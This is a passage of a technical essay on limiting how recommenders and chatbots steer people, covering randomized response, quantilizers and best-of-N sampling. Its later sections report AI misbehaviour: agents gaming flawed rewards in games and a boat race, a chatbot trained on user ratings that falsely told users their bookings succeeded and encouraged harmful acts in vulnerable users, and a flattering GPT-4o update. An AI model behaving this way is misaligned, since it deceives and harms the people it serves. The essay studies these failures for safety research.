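RAPPOR handles this with two layers of noise. In the first, called the permanent randomized response, the device flips the coins once, stores the noisy answer and uses it in place of the truth from then on. A company that averages thousands of reports from that device can recover only the stored answer, which in the coin example still has a 25% chance of being wrong.

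If a device sent its stored answers unchanged, a company could recognize it by its pattern of answers to many questions, which would be the same every time. RAPPOR therefore adds a second layer, the instantaneous randomized response, which puts fresh noise on every report. In one setting, the device reports "yes" 75% of the time if the stored answer is "yes" and 50% of the time if it is "no". Any single report is then at most 1.4 times as likely under one true answer as under the other. For many reports taken together, the maximum ratio rises toward 3 but can't exceed it.

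With permanent noise, the factor of 3 covers a person's whole history with a platform, as long as everything the platform shows them depends only on one stored answer. For example, a vulnerable person is at most three times as likely as anyone else to see the casino ad 50 times in a year. A ceiling on each separate draw is a weaker limit on steering because it can allow much larger differences to build up over months.

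The disadvantage is that mistakes are also permanent. Under the best targeting rule, the same quarter of non-vulnerable users would get the casino ad every day, and the same quarter of vulnerable users would never get it.

### What permanent noise leaves exposed

The guarantee is weaker if the true answer changes. Each new answer gets its own stored noise, and a company can learn more by combining related answers. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme case of a device that reports its owner's age in days. Each day's report has fresh noise, but the true answer always rises by one, so a company could eventually work out the person's age.

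This weakness matters for feedback loops because steering changes people. As someone gradually becomes absorbed in gambling, their interest passes through several levels, and the device draws new noise at each one. A company collecting these reports can see the trend more reliably than any one level. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest spreading a fixed total of ε over time, so that each new report carries less information. The company would then find it harder to follow changes in taste, including those it had no part in causing.

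A person with several devices or accounts also gets a separate draw of noise on each one. If the company can link three devices that randomize their answers independently, the majority answer is right 84% of the time. Asking several related questions has the same effect, so a platform that asks about poker, sports betting and late-night spending learns more about a person's gambling than it could from one question.

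### Recommenders that use noisy data

A recommender normally uses a long record of ratings or views, so it needs many noisy answers from each person. *Two Differentially Private Rating Collection Mechanisms for Recommender Systems* (Zheng, 2018) applies randomized response to the rating for every item, treating "no rating" as a sixth option beside one to five stars. If the guarantee for each item is ε, a profile of n items has the weaker guarantee nε.

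For example, Netflix once released ratings of 17,770 films by users who had rated 209 films each on average. At ε = 1 per film, the method would turn a missing rating into a random star rating about 65% of the time. An average user would therefore send more than 11,000 false ratings, far outnumbering the real ones. Even then, the guarantee for the full profile would have an ε of 17,770, which is no protection. Zheng proves limits on the resulting error but does not test the method on real ratings.

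Noise is especially damaging to recommendations when each person has rated few items. *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié, 2012) studies how many users a recommender needs to sort N items into groups with similar appeal. If each person has rated a fixed fraction of the catalog, the number grows roughly as N log N. If each has rated only a small number w, it grows at least as fast as N²/w. With 10,000 items and ten ratings per person, these formulas give about 92,000 and 10 million users, ignoring constants and the effect of ε.

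*Towards a More Reliable Privacy-preserving Recommender System* (Jiang, Li and Lin, 2017) describes a system that got better accuracy by keeping most of the personal data on each user's device. The server stores only the part of the model that describes films. Each device sends the server suggested changes to that part, using both layers of noise to hide which films its owner has rated. As a result, the device also sends fake changes for some films the owner never rated, made to resemble the real ones.

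The accuracy score was the chance that, given one film the user had rated and one they had not, the system ranked the rated film higher. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding privacy protection lowered the score by 0.03 on MovieLens-100K (943 users), 0.07 on MovieLens-1M (6,040 users), and 0.05 on a sample of 10,000 Netflix users. Varying ε from 0.0625 to 4 made little difference. But these values cover a single round of training, and the total ε grows over as many as 100 rounds.

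This design shows how a recommender can protect users' privacy without limiting its ability to steer them. The part of the model that describes the user learns from the user's true ratings and never leaves the device. The company can't see it, but the device can still use it to pick the film most likely to influence that person. Noise limits targeting only if the system uses the noisy information to choose its output.

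In *A Validated Privacy-Utility Preserving Recommendation System with Local Differential Privacy*, Rahali, Laurent and colleagues (2021) tested a system that does choose from noisy information. Each user sends a search engine an interest profile protected by both layers of noise, and the recommender uses it to assign the user to one of five groups. At ε = 0.58, it assigned about 80% of users to the same group as it would have using their true profiles.

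That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the stated privacy guarantee. If the five groups were equally large and the guarantee covered the entire profile, no method could assign more than 31% of users to the correct group at ε = 0.58. Either a few groups contained most of the users, or the guarantee covers only part of each profile. In either case, the result does not show that a recommender can personalize well under a strict limit on targeting.

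### Apple's noisy choice of ads

Researchers at Apple proposed adding the noise to the recommendation itself (Laro, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations*). A company that charges advertisers each time an ad is shown needs exact counts, so it can't add noise to the record of which ads people saw. In their system, the server sends a phone a list of candidate ads. The phone scores them using private data, picks one partly at random and reports its exact choice to the server.

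Given n ads, randomized response picks the top scorer with probability e^ε/(n − 1 + e^ε) and each of the others with probability 1/(n − 1 + e^ε). Laro and colleagues point out that this is the epsilon-greedy method of exploration, although epsilon means something different there. The earlier feed of 1,000 videos, which explored 10% of the time, showed its top video about 9,000 times as often as any other. That corresponds to a privacy ε of about 9.1, so ordinary exploration does very little to limit targeting.

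The noise affects the choice of ad, so the limit on steering applies even though the phone has access to its owner's true interests. For two people with the same list of candidates, no ad is more than e^ε times as likely for one as for the other. The table shows the effect of different values of ε. The third column applies to a single yes-or-no report like the one about gambling.

| ε | Largest ratio between two people | Best targeting rule reaches (vulnerable users / the rest) | Chance of the top ad, 10 candidates | Chance of the top ad, 100 candidates |
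|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% / 48% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% / 27% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% / 12% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% / 1% | 94% | 60% |

Laro and colleagues simulated the system on public data from Alibaba and on records from Apple's search ads. At ε = 1, it performed worse than showing ads without personalization, but at ε = 5 it performed almost as well as full personalization. It performed best when the server first cut the list to a moderate length, which left fewer poor candidates that could be chosen at random.

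At the level of randomness where personalization worked well, one person could still be 148 times as likely as another to get a particular ad, which is almost no limit on targeting. The conflict between personalizing ads and limiting targeting is hard to avoid, because a system needs the same information to find an ad that suits someone as to find one that exploits them.

Laro and colleagues suggest strengthening the privacy at ε = 5 by shuffling the phones' reports, so that the server can count how often each ad appeared but cannot link it to the people who saw it. This would make it harder to learn about individuals from the reports, but it would not reduce steering, because each phone would still choose ads in the same way.

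The proposal also leaves people's reactions unprotected. If the server can link a click on a casino ad to the person who made it, the click may reveal more than the noise concealed. A recommender that learns from reactions would need to add noise to them too, or the feedback loop would continue through the clicks. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because users reveal a lot in their messages and enough noise to hide it would make the answers useless.

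These recommender studies measured accuracy, revenue or privacy, but none tested whether the noise made people less likely to change their preferences or habits.

### Google's Topics API

Google's Privacy Sandbox was a project to replace the tracking that advertisers do with third-party cookies, small files that let an ad company recognize the same person on different websites. As part of the project, Google added the Topics API, a system that used random noise, to Chrome. The browser itself worked out a person's interests from the sites they visited and shared only a few broad subjects with advertisers.

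According to Google's *Topics API for Web*, the browser computed each user's top five topics every week. It then drew one of the five at random, but 5% of the time it drew a topic from the full list instead. An ad company could receive at most three topics, one for each of the last three weeks. It could receive one of the user's real interests only if it had already encountered the user on pages about that topic.

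Google's *Enable Interest-based advertising with Topics API* explains that the 5% chance of a random topic ensured a minimum number of users for every topic. This gives each topic a low minimum probability. If the full list had 400 topics, a given topic outside a person's top five would have a 0.05/400, or 0.0125%, chance of being returned. A topic in the top five would have a 0.95/5 + 0.0125%, or about 19%, chance, which is 1,521 times as high. If 5% of people had gambling among their top five, a returned gambling topic would be in the person's top five about 99% of the time.

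The draw from the top five protected people more than the 5% noise did. In any one week, a site would see the gambling topic for only 19% of the people who had it in their top five. But this protection weakens with repeated visits. If someone's interests stay the same and they visit the same site every week for 20 weeks, each of their five topics has about a 92% chance of coming up at least twice. A random topic would almost never come up twice, so a company could ignore any topic that appeared only once and keep a nearly complete list of real interests.

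Such lists could also help companies recognize a person across sites. Google argued that this would be difficult because two sites had only a one-in-five chance of receiving the same topic for the same person in the same week. This argument is reasonable for a single week, but two sites comparing lists built up over months would have much more to match.

Topics could also reveal new information about a person. *Early design review for the Topics API*, from the web standards body W3C, acknowledges that a company using cookies might not have known which subjects were among a person's top interests overall.

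Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire Topics and most of the other Privacy Sandbox technologies. It cited "low levels of adoption", according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*. Xiao (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, connected the decision on Topics to Chrome's choice to keep its existing approach to third-party cookies. Chrome 144 marked Topics as deprecated in January 2026, and Google planned to remove it in a later version. Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Lessons from the Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, observe that after years of efforts to reduce web tracking, it remains unclear how to get both enough privacy and enough usefulness.

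The decision to keep cookies also undermined Topics as a limit on steering. An ad company that could track someone across sites with cookies could combine the noisy topics with a detailed browsing record. Noise in one source doesn't limit targeting if the company can get the same facts from another.

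## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the best options

Randomized response limits how differently a platform can treat two people, but not how much pressure it can apply to everyone. Quantilizers do limit that pressure. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction q and draws one of them at random.

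MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, describes a system designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market. If a crash is the most profitable outcome, a maximizer will cause one. A system that instead picks at random from the top 10% of actions a human trader might take would rarely crash the market, because human traders almost never do. It would still usually earn more than an average trader, because it ignores the bottom 90% of actions.

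### Definition and proof

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference distribution, and U(a) its proxy score. A q-quantilizer, with q above 0 and at most 1, works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by U, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the list, keeping actions until their combined reference probability reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
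3. Draw one of the kept actions, in proportion to the probability kept for each.

The kept probabilities add up to q, so step 3 divides each of them by q. An action above the cutoff therefore gets probability D(a)/q, the action at the cutoff gets at most that, and every action below it gets zero. In all three cases

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. At q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the reference. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer that chooses among the actions the reference might take.

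Now suppose each action has a hidden cost C(a) that the proxy leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. The expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)C(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)C(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times the reference's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only that the reference's average harm is low enough to be acceptable even when multiplied by 1/q.

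Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better tradeoff. If a rule chooses some action t times as often as the reference does, and all the hidden cost comes from that action, the expected cost is t times the reference's. A rule that guarantees at most 1/q times the reference's cost must therefore choose no action more than 1/q times as often as the reference does. Among the rules that meet this limit, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score, because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows before giving any to lower-scoring ones.

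### A feed of 1,000 posts

Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts, and the reference distribution gives each the same probability. Predicted watch time averages 20 seconds, but the top post is at 150 seconds, the second is at 130, and only 50 posts reach a minute. The top post is also harmful in a way that watch time doesn't measure. Suppose that seeing it is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds of good viewing.

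| q | Posts kept | Chance of the harmful post | Average watch time | Watch time lost, compared with always showing the top post | Watch time minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 150 s | 0 | −850 s |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 111 s | 26% | 11 s |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2% | 80 s | 47% | 60 s |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 66 s | 56% | 56 s |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 34 s | 77% | 32 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 s | 87% | 19 s |

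The best value of q in the table is 0.05, which cuts the harmful post's share from 100% to 2% but gives up almost half the watch time. A company paid by the minute watched would probably not accept that loss voluntarily.

The best q also depends on the size of the harm, which the designer doesn't know. If the post were ten times as harmful, q = 0.05 would have a net value of 80 − 200 = −120 seconds. The best row would then be q = 0.5, with a net value of 14 seconds.

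### How strict the selection can be

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which strict selection does worse than no selection. A language model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it overrates a superficial feature of the third answer. Sampling from the language model without selection gives an average acceptability of 0.74, while always choosing the answer with the highest reward gives 0.4.

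A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would pick the first answer 96% of the time and the third 4% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88. With q = 0.05, it would pick the third answer 40% of the time, and the average would fall to 0.70, lower than with no selection.

A designer could try to choose q, the fraction of options to keep, from the correlation ρ between the proxy and what people want. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that a q below √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive when large errors in the proxy are common enough. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about half of the options. Keeping only the top 10% would require a correlation of about 0.995, and keeping the top 1% would require about 0.99995. Few measures of what people want are likely to be that accurate.

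The distribution of the errors matters as much as their average size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* simulated repeatedly picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 random options, which is similar to using a very small q. True value kept rising with stricter selection when the errors were normally distributed, but it never rose significantly above zero when they followed a Lévy distribution, in which enormous errors are fairly common.

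Proxies also fail by omitting things that matter. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and maximizing such a proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy measures only happiness. Maximizing the proxy yields 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

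If the reference draws evenly from all the feasible combinations, it averages 1.9 units each of happiness and beauty, or 3.8 in total. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages about 3.8 units of happiness and 1.2 of beauty. Its total of 5.0 is higher than both the reference's and the maximizer's, because many of the high-happiness combinations still include some beauty.

Neth also points out that maximizing a proxy doesn't always make things worse. Someone who starts with 2 units of each has a total of 4, so even the maximizer's 4.25 is a small improvement.

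### When the hidden part can also be good

The cost bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) drops this assumption and writes the true value of an action as U(a) + I(a), where the hidden reward I may be positive or negative. The reference distribution comes from human demonstrations. Its average hidden reward is at least −k, on the reasoning that people may forget to mention something important in their instructions but will usually still do it when they demonstrate the task.

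If the hidden reward never exceeds some limit c, the quantilizer's true value is at least

(average proxy score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, this is Taylor's bound. A positive c weakens it, because small hidden benefits in most actions can mask a large harm in one. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 posts have a hidden benefit of 2 seconds each and the top post has a hidden harm of 2,998 seconds. The average is −1, the same as in the table, but with q = 0.1 the expected hidden reward is −28 instead of the table's −10. Carey shows that quantilizing still gives the best guarantee in this case.

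The result is different if harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't. Every post the quantilizer keeps could be as harmful as possible, while a post it drops is so valuable that the reference's average still looks fine. The quantilizer would then cause the maximum harm and have a lower proxy score than the maximizer. Carey proves that the best guarantee in this case always comes from one of the two extremes, maximizing or imitating.

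If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. Every other policy chooses some action more often than the reference does and another less often. If the first action is hugely harmful and the second hugely beneficial, the two can cancel out in the reference's average reward while the policy's average is arbitrarily low.

The next table applies these results to the feed of 1,000 posts. It gives the lowest possible true value when the reference's average hidden reward is at least −1 second.

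| Hidden reward | Imitate the reference | Quantilize, q = 0.1 | Always show the top post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 19 s | 56 s | −850 s |
| Never below −50 s, no upper limit | 19 s | 16 s | 100 s |
| No limit either way | 19 s | No guarantee | No guarantee |

It is debatable which row fits a real feed. A post about a product recall might hold people's attention for only five seconds and still prevent a serious injury, but with q = 0.1 the feed would never show it. A quantilizer is therefore safest when the reference distribution contains few options that are very valuable but hold little attention, or when people can get those options elsewhere.

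Carey also rules out the shortcut of adding a bonus for resembling human behavior to the proxy score and then picking the action with the highest total. This rule still selects a single action, and if there are very many possible actions, that action has almost no probability under the reference. It could therefore do enormous hidden harm without raising the reference's average harm much.

### Three tests on computer games

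Carey tested quantilizers on three games, giving each learning agent a flawed proxy.

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
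- **Video Pinball.** The player has to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counts only the points. The maximizer trapped the ball.

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to copy the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of recorded human games, ranked by the proxy. An imitator was trained on all of the recordings.

In all three games, the quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximizer. But they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than the imitator, so ignoring the proxy would have given a better true score in those games. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too generous.

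The results also didn't follow the theory closely. A quantilizer had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one game whose hidden reward had an upper limit, yet its result there was weak. One reason may be the small amount of data. The top 1% contained about 38 recordings for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a stricter q didn't consistently raise the proxy score, which suggests that the networks were poor copies of the intended quantilizer. A feed could avoid this problem by ranking its actual candidates and drawing from them directly.

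### Randomness when the reward signal is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a similar problem in which an agent moves between states and observes a false reward in some of them. One example is a boat-racing program that scored well by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. They prove that if any reward could be false in any way, every agent's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst possible. Randomness helps only with some assumption about how common the errors are.

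Their quantilizer keeps every state whose observed reward is at least δ and picks one at random. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a fraction f of states report false rewards. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states to qualify. At most f/(1 − δ) of the kept states are then false. In the worst case these are worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

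δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are false, the agent gets at least 0.94 and loses at most 0.06 compared with an agent that knows which rewards are real. Under the same assumptions, a maximizer can lose almost everything. So can an agent that treats the reward only as evidence of what people want, because it cannot tell which states are false.

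Everitt and colleagues compare quantilizers to sorting programs that shuffle a list first, in case someone has arranged it to slow them down. Choosing at random helps because a maximizer seeks out high rewards, and false rewards are often among the highest. It wouldn't help if false rewards occurred in random places.

They also show that simpler kinds of randomness don't give this protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1, and hundreds of others lead to a single state with a false reward of exactly 1. Epsilon-greedy favors the state with the false reward, and its random exploration usually leads there too. Softmax, which favors high-scoring actions without always choosing the best, has the same problem. The quantilizer chooses at random between the two states rather than among the hundreds of actions, so it picks the good one half the time.

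A feed would need a similar precaution against near-copies of a harmful post. A platform could group posts by what makes people watch them, then pick a group at random before picking a post from it, but someone would have to identify the groups.

In a small experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile reported a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and either one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

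| Agent | One goal tile | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The formula gives a recommended δ of 0.8 for this grid. That setting worked well with four goal tiles but barely beat softmax with one goal tile, where the assumption that high rewards are common was badly wrong. Results also varied greatly between runs, because each quantilizer settled on one tile and stayed there.

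### When only harmful options score well

Stuart Armstrong raised the possibility that an action can reach a high proxy score only by doing harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts are manipulative and hold people's attention longer than any honest post. The reference shows a manipulative post 10% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 shows only manipulative posts. The guarantee still holds, but it limits manipulative posts to ten times 10%, which is 100%, so it offers no protection.

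Armstrong concludes that a proxy like this is terrible and that no quantilizer can make up for it. Even with a better proxy, q can be too large, so that mediocre actions dominate, or too small, so that only harmful ones remain. One suggestion is to choose among all actions that score within a certain percentage of the best. This would work in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning. But in the feed of 1,000 posts, the harmful post is the only one within 10% of the top score, so with a 10% cutoff the platform would show it every time.

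Capping the proxy is more promising. If the platform stopped counting watch time after 60 seconds, 50 posts would tie for first place. Picking one of them at random would give the same result as q = 0.05, with a 2% chance of showing the harmful post. Armstrong's version also requires people to be confident that at least one safe action reaches the cap, because similar safe actions probably exist too. For a feed, reviewers could check whether people watch plenty of honest posts for a minute.

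A quantilizer could also discard the very top of the ranking. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't do this. Dropping the ten highest-scoring posts and drawing from the next 90 would remove the harmful post and reduce average watch time only from 66 to 61 seconds. The drawback is that each remaining post becomes 11.1 times as likely as under the reference, up from ten times, so a harmful post ranked 20th would become slightly more common. Taylor's proof gives no reason to cut the top because it assumes that harm could be anywhere, but a designer who expects errors to be worst among the highest scores has reason to do so.

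### Many choices in a row

A feed makes many choices for the same person. If each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the reference, a particular sequence of T choices can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and 30 posts, that factor is 10³⁰. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

This matters less if the harm from each post adds up, because the expected total is then at most 1/q times the reference's. But the larger limit applies if harm requires a particular combination, as with the earlier video that changes a viewer's mind after three showings. In that example, the chance of harm grew more than 500-fold, about half the theoretical maximum of 10³.

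A platform could apply the quantilizer to whole sequences. It would draw many sequences of 30 posts from the reference, rank them by total watch time and choose one at random from the top 10%. Anything that could happen to the viewer over those 30 posts would be at most ten times as likely as under the reference. But the average watch time would be only about 27 seconds per post, compared with 66 seconds when the platform quantilizes each post separately. Most of the benefit of personalization disappears because good and bad posts average out within a sequence.

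Vanessa Kosoy developed a compromise in 2018 for situations that a Markov decision process can describe. This is a model in which a system moves between a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The hidden penalty depends on the state and adds up over time. Let Z(s) be the share of time the system spends in state s, with later steps counting less. The best policy maximizes

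(average reward) − η × (largest value of Z(s) under the policy ÷ Z(s) under the reference),

where η sets how much weight the designer gives to hidden penalties. The ceiling thus applies to the time spent in each state rather than to each action. Kosoy proves that the best policy needs to look only at the current state, if later rewards lose value at a constant rate, and that a computer can find it efficiently.

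To use this in a feed, the states would have to describe the viewer as well as the post on the screen. If "has seen the video three times and changed their mind" is a state, the policy can limit the time people spend in it to a fixed multiple of the time they would spend there under the reference policy. States that describe only the post would miss this accumulated effect. The platform would also need an accurate model of how posts change people. It would need the same model to steer them, so it would have to be kept from using the model for anything but the safeguard.

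### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

LessWrong contributor itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a limited output length. An optimizer that can send n bits can choose among 2ⁿ messages. In a long random list of strategies, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and its position takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer with slightly more than log₂(1/q) bits can therefore do as well on the proxy as a q-quantilizer. The reverse also holds, up to a constant number of bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure.

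However, the equivalence holds for the proxy score but not for the hidden cost. In the feed, q = 0.1 is 3.3 bits, enough to choose among ten posts. A restricted optimizer that always chooses from the same ten posts will show the harmful one every time if it is on the list and scores highest. If the platform instead draws ten new posts from the reference each time, the harmful post makes the list only about 1% of the time. This version approximates a quantilizer, and chatbot developers use the same method when they sample several answers and keep the best. The safety comes from drawing the list at random, which a limit on output length doesn't do.

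The argument is stronger for very small values of q. Thirty posts at 3.3 bits each carry about 100 bits, which matches the factor of 10³⁰ for sequences. A sufficiently capable system might do a lot with 100 well-chosen bits. This is a reason not to choose a tiny q for whole strategies, where even a low chance of each dangerous action under the reference gives little protection.

### What could serve as the reference distribution?

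All of these guarantees depend on the reference distribution, and existing feeds have already influenced most of the obvious candidates for it. A viewer's own history is probably the worst candidate. If earlier recommendations raised gambling videos to 10% of what someone watches, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses this history may show them only gambling videos. The baseline for the guarantee would include the effects of past steering as if they were the person's natural behavior.

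A chronological feed has a similar problem because people keep following accounts they found through the personalized feed, as the experiment on X showed. Drawing evenly from all uploads doesn't depend on any one viewer's past. But uploaders learn what the recommender rewards, so the catalog may contain more attention-grabbing posts than it would have without the feed. An even draw also gives more weight to anyone who uploads many copies.

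Human editors could choose the posts instead, but their choices would reflect their own tastes and might not vary enough. If a good model of an editor predicts with near certainty that the editor would lead with one story, that story fills the top 10% as well as the other 90%, and the quantilizer has nothing else to choose. The platform could use many editors with different views, but this would cost more.

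A platform could also keep a small random group of new users on an unpersonalized feed and use their choices as the reference for everyone else. Past recommendations would have affected these people less than existing users. But they would still see the same catalog, and their tastes would differ from those of many individual viewers. The simulations of drifting interests showed that even a random feed may change what people like.

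The bound on expected harm requires a reference whose average harm is low, which people can check directly, but the reference can still carry some past influence. If reviewers examine 3,000 random draws from the reference and find nothing seriously harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then show seriously harmful posts less than 1% of the time. To get the same assurance at q = 0.01, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 draws. Some of the reviews would also have to cover what a person sees over weeks or months, because reviewers who look at single posts would miss harm that builds up through repetition.

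## Choosing among several sampled chatbot answers

A platform has to find a reference distribution for its feed, but a chatbot's language model already provides one by assigning a probability to every possible answer. A company can therefore draw several answers to a request and send the user the one that scores highest. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of answers drawn. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. When approval is the proxy, both selection and training favor answers that please the user, including some that are false or harmful.

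### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated answers more likely, and the updated chatbot was used for the next round.

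Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted approval for it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues and gave harmful answers to them and normal advice to everyone else. It learned these tactics without being shown them, because its random sampling occasionally produced a slightly more pleasing answer, which training then reinforced.

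The remedies did not work well. Adding standard safety examples had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. The study's main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted at their gullibility.

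Meta has done similar training with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI messages would receive a heart emoji, as about 0.1% do. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a weighted mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on predicted hearts and by 28% with a larger one, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

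The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation, it also learned to say goodbye too early. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not report targeted manipulation, but did not measure whether users' beliefs or habits had changed.

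### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

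OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching flattering answers that users liked.

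How much human ratings favor agreement depends heavily on who gives them and what the raters are asked to judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For such claims in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning that raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer.

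### Why best-of-N has a ceiling

Best-of-N has three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the request from the language model, independently of one another.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the language model gives a particular answer with probability p. Best-of-N can return that answer only if at least one of the N draws produces it. The chance of this is

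1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

Therefore, no answer is more than N times as likely as it would be under the language model alone. This holds for every request and every reward model, however inaccurate its scores are.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Let F be the chance that one draw scores no higher than the answer, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the answer wins with probability

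F^N − G^N = (F − G)(F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)G + … + G^(N−1)).

The first factor, F − G, is p. The second has N terms, none greater than 1, so the ceiling is the same. The effect depends on rank through this second factor. With N = 10, a rare answer at the very top of the ranking becomes almost ten times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 50 times less likely.

A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same ceiling as best-of-N, so its expected hidden harm is also at most N times the language model's own. It makes slightly better use of the proxy. If no single answer is very common, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns an answer at the 95th percentile of the ranking on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. But best-of-N is easier to run, because the company doesn't have to work out where the top tenth begins.

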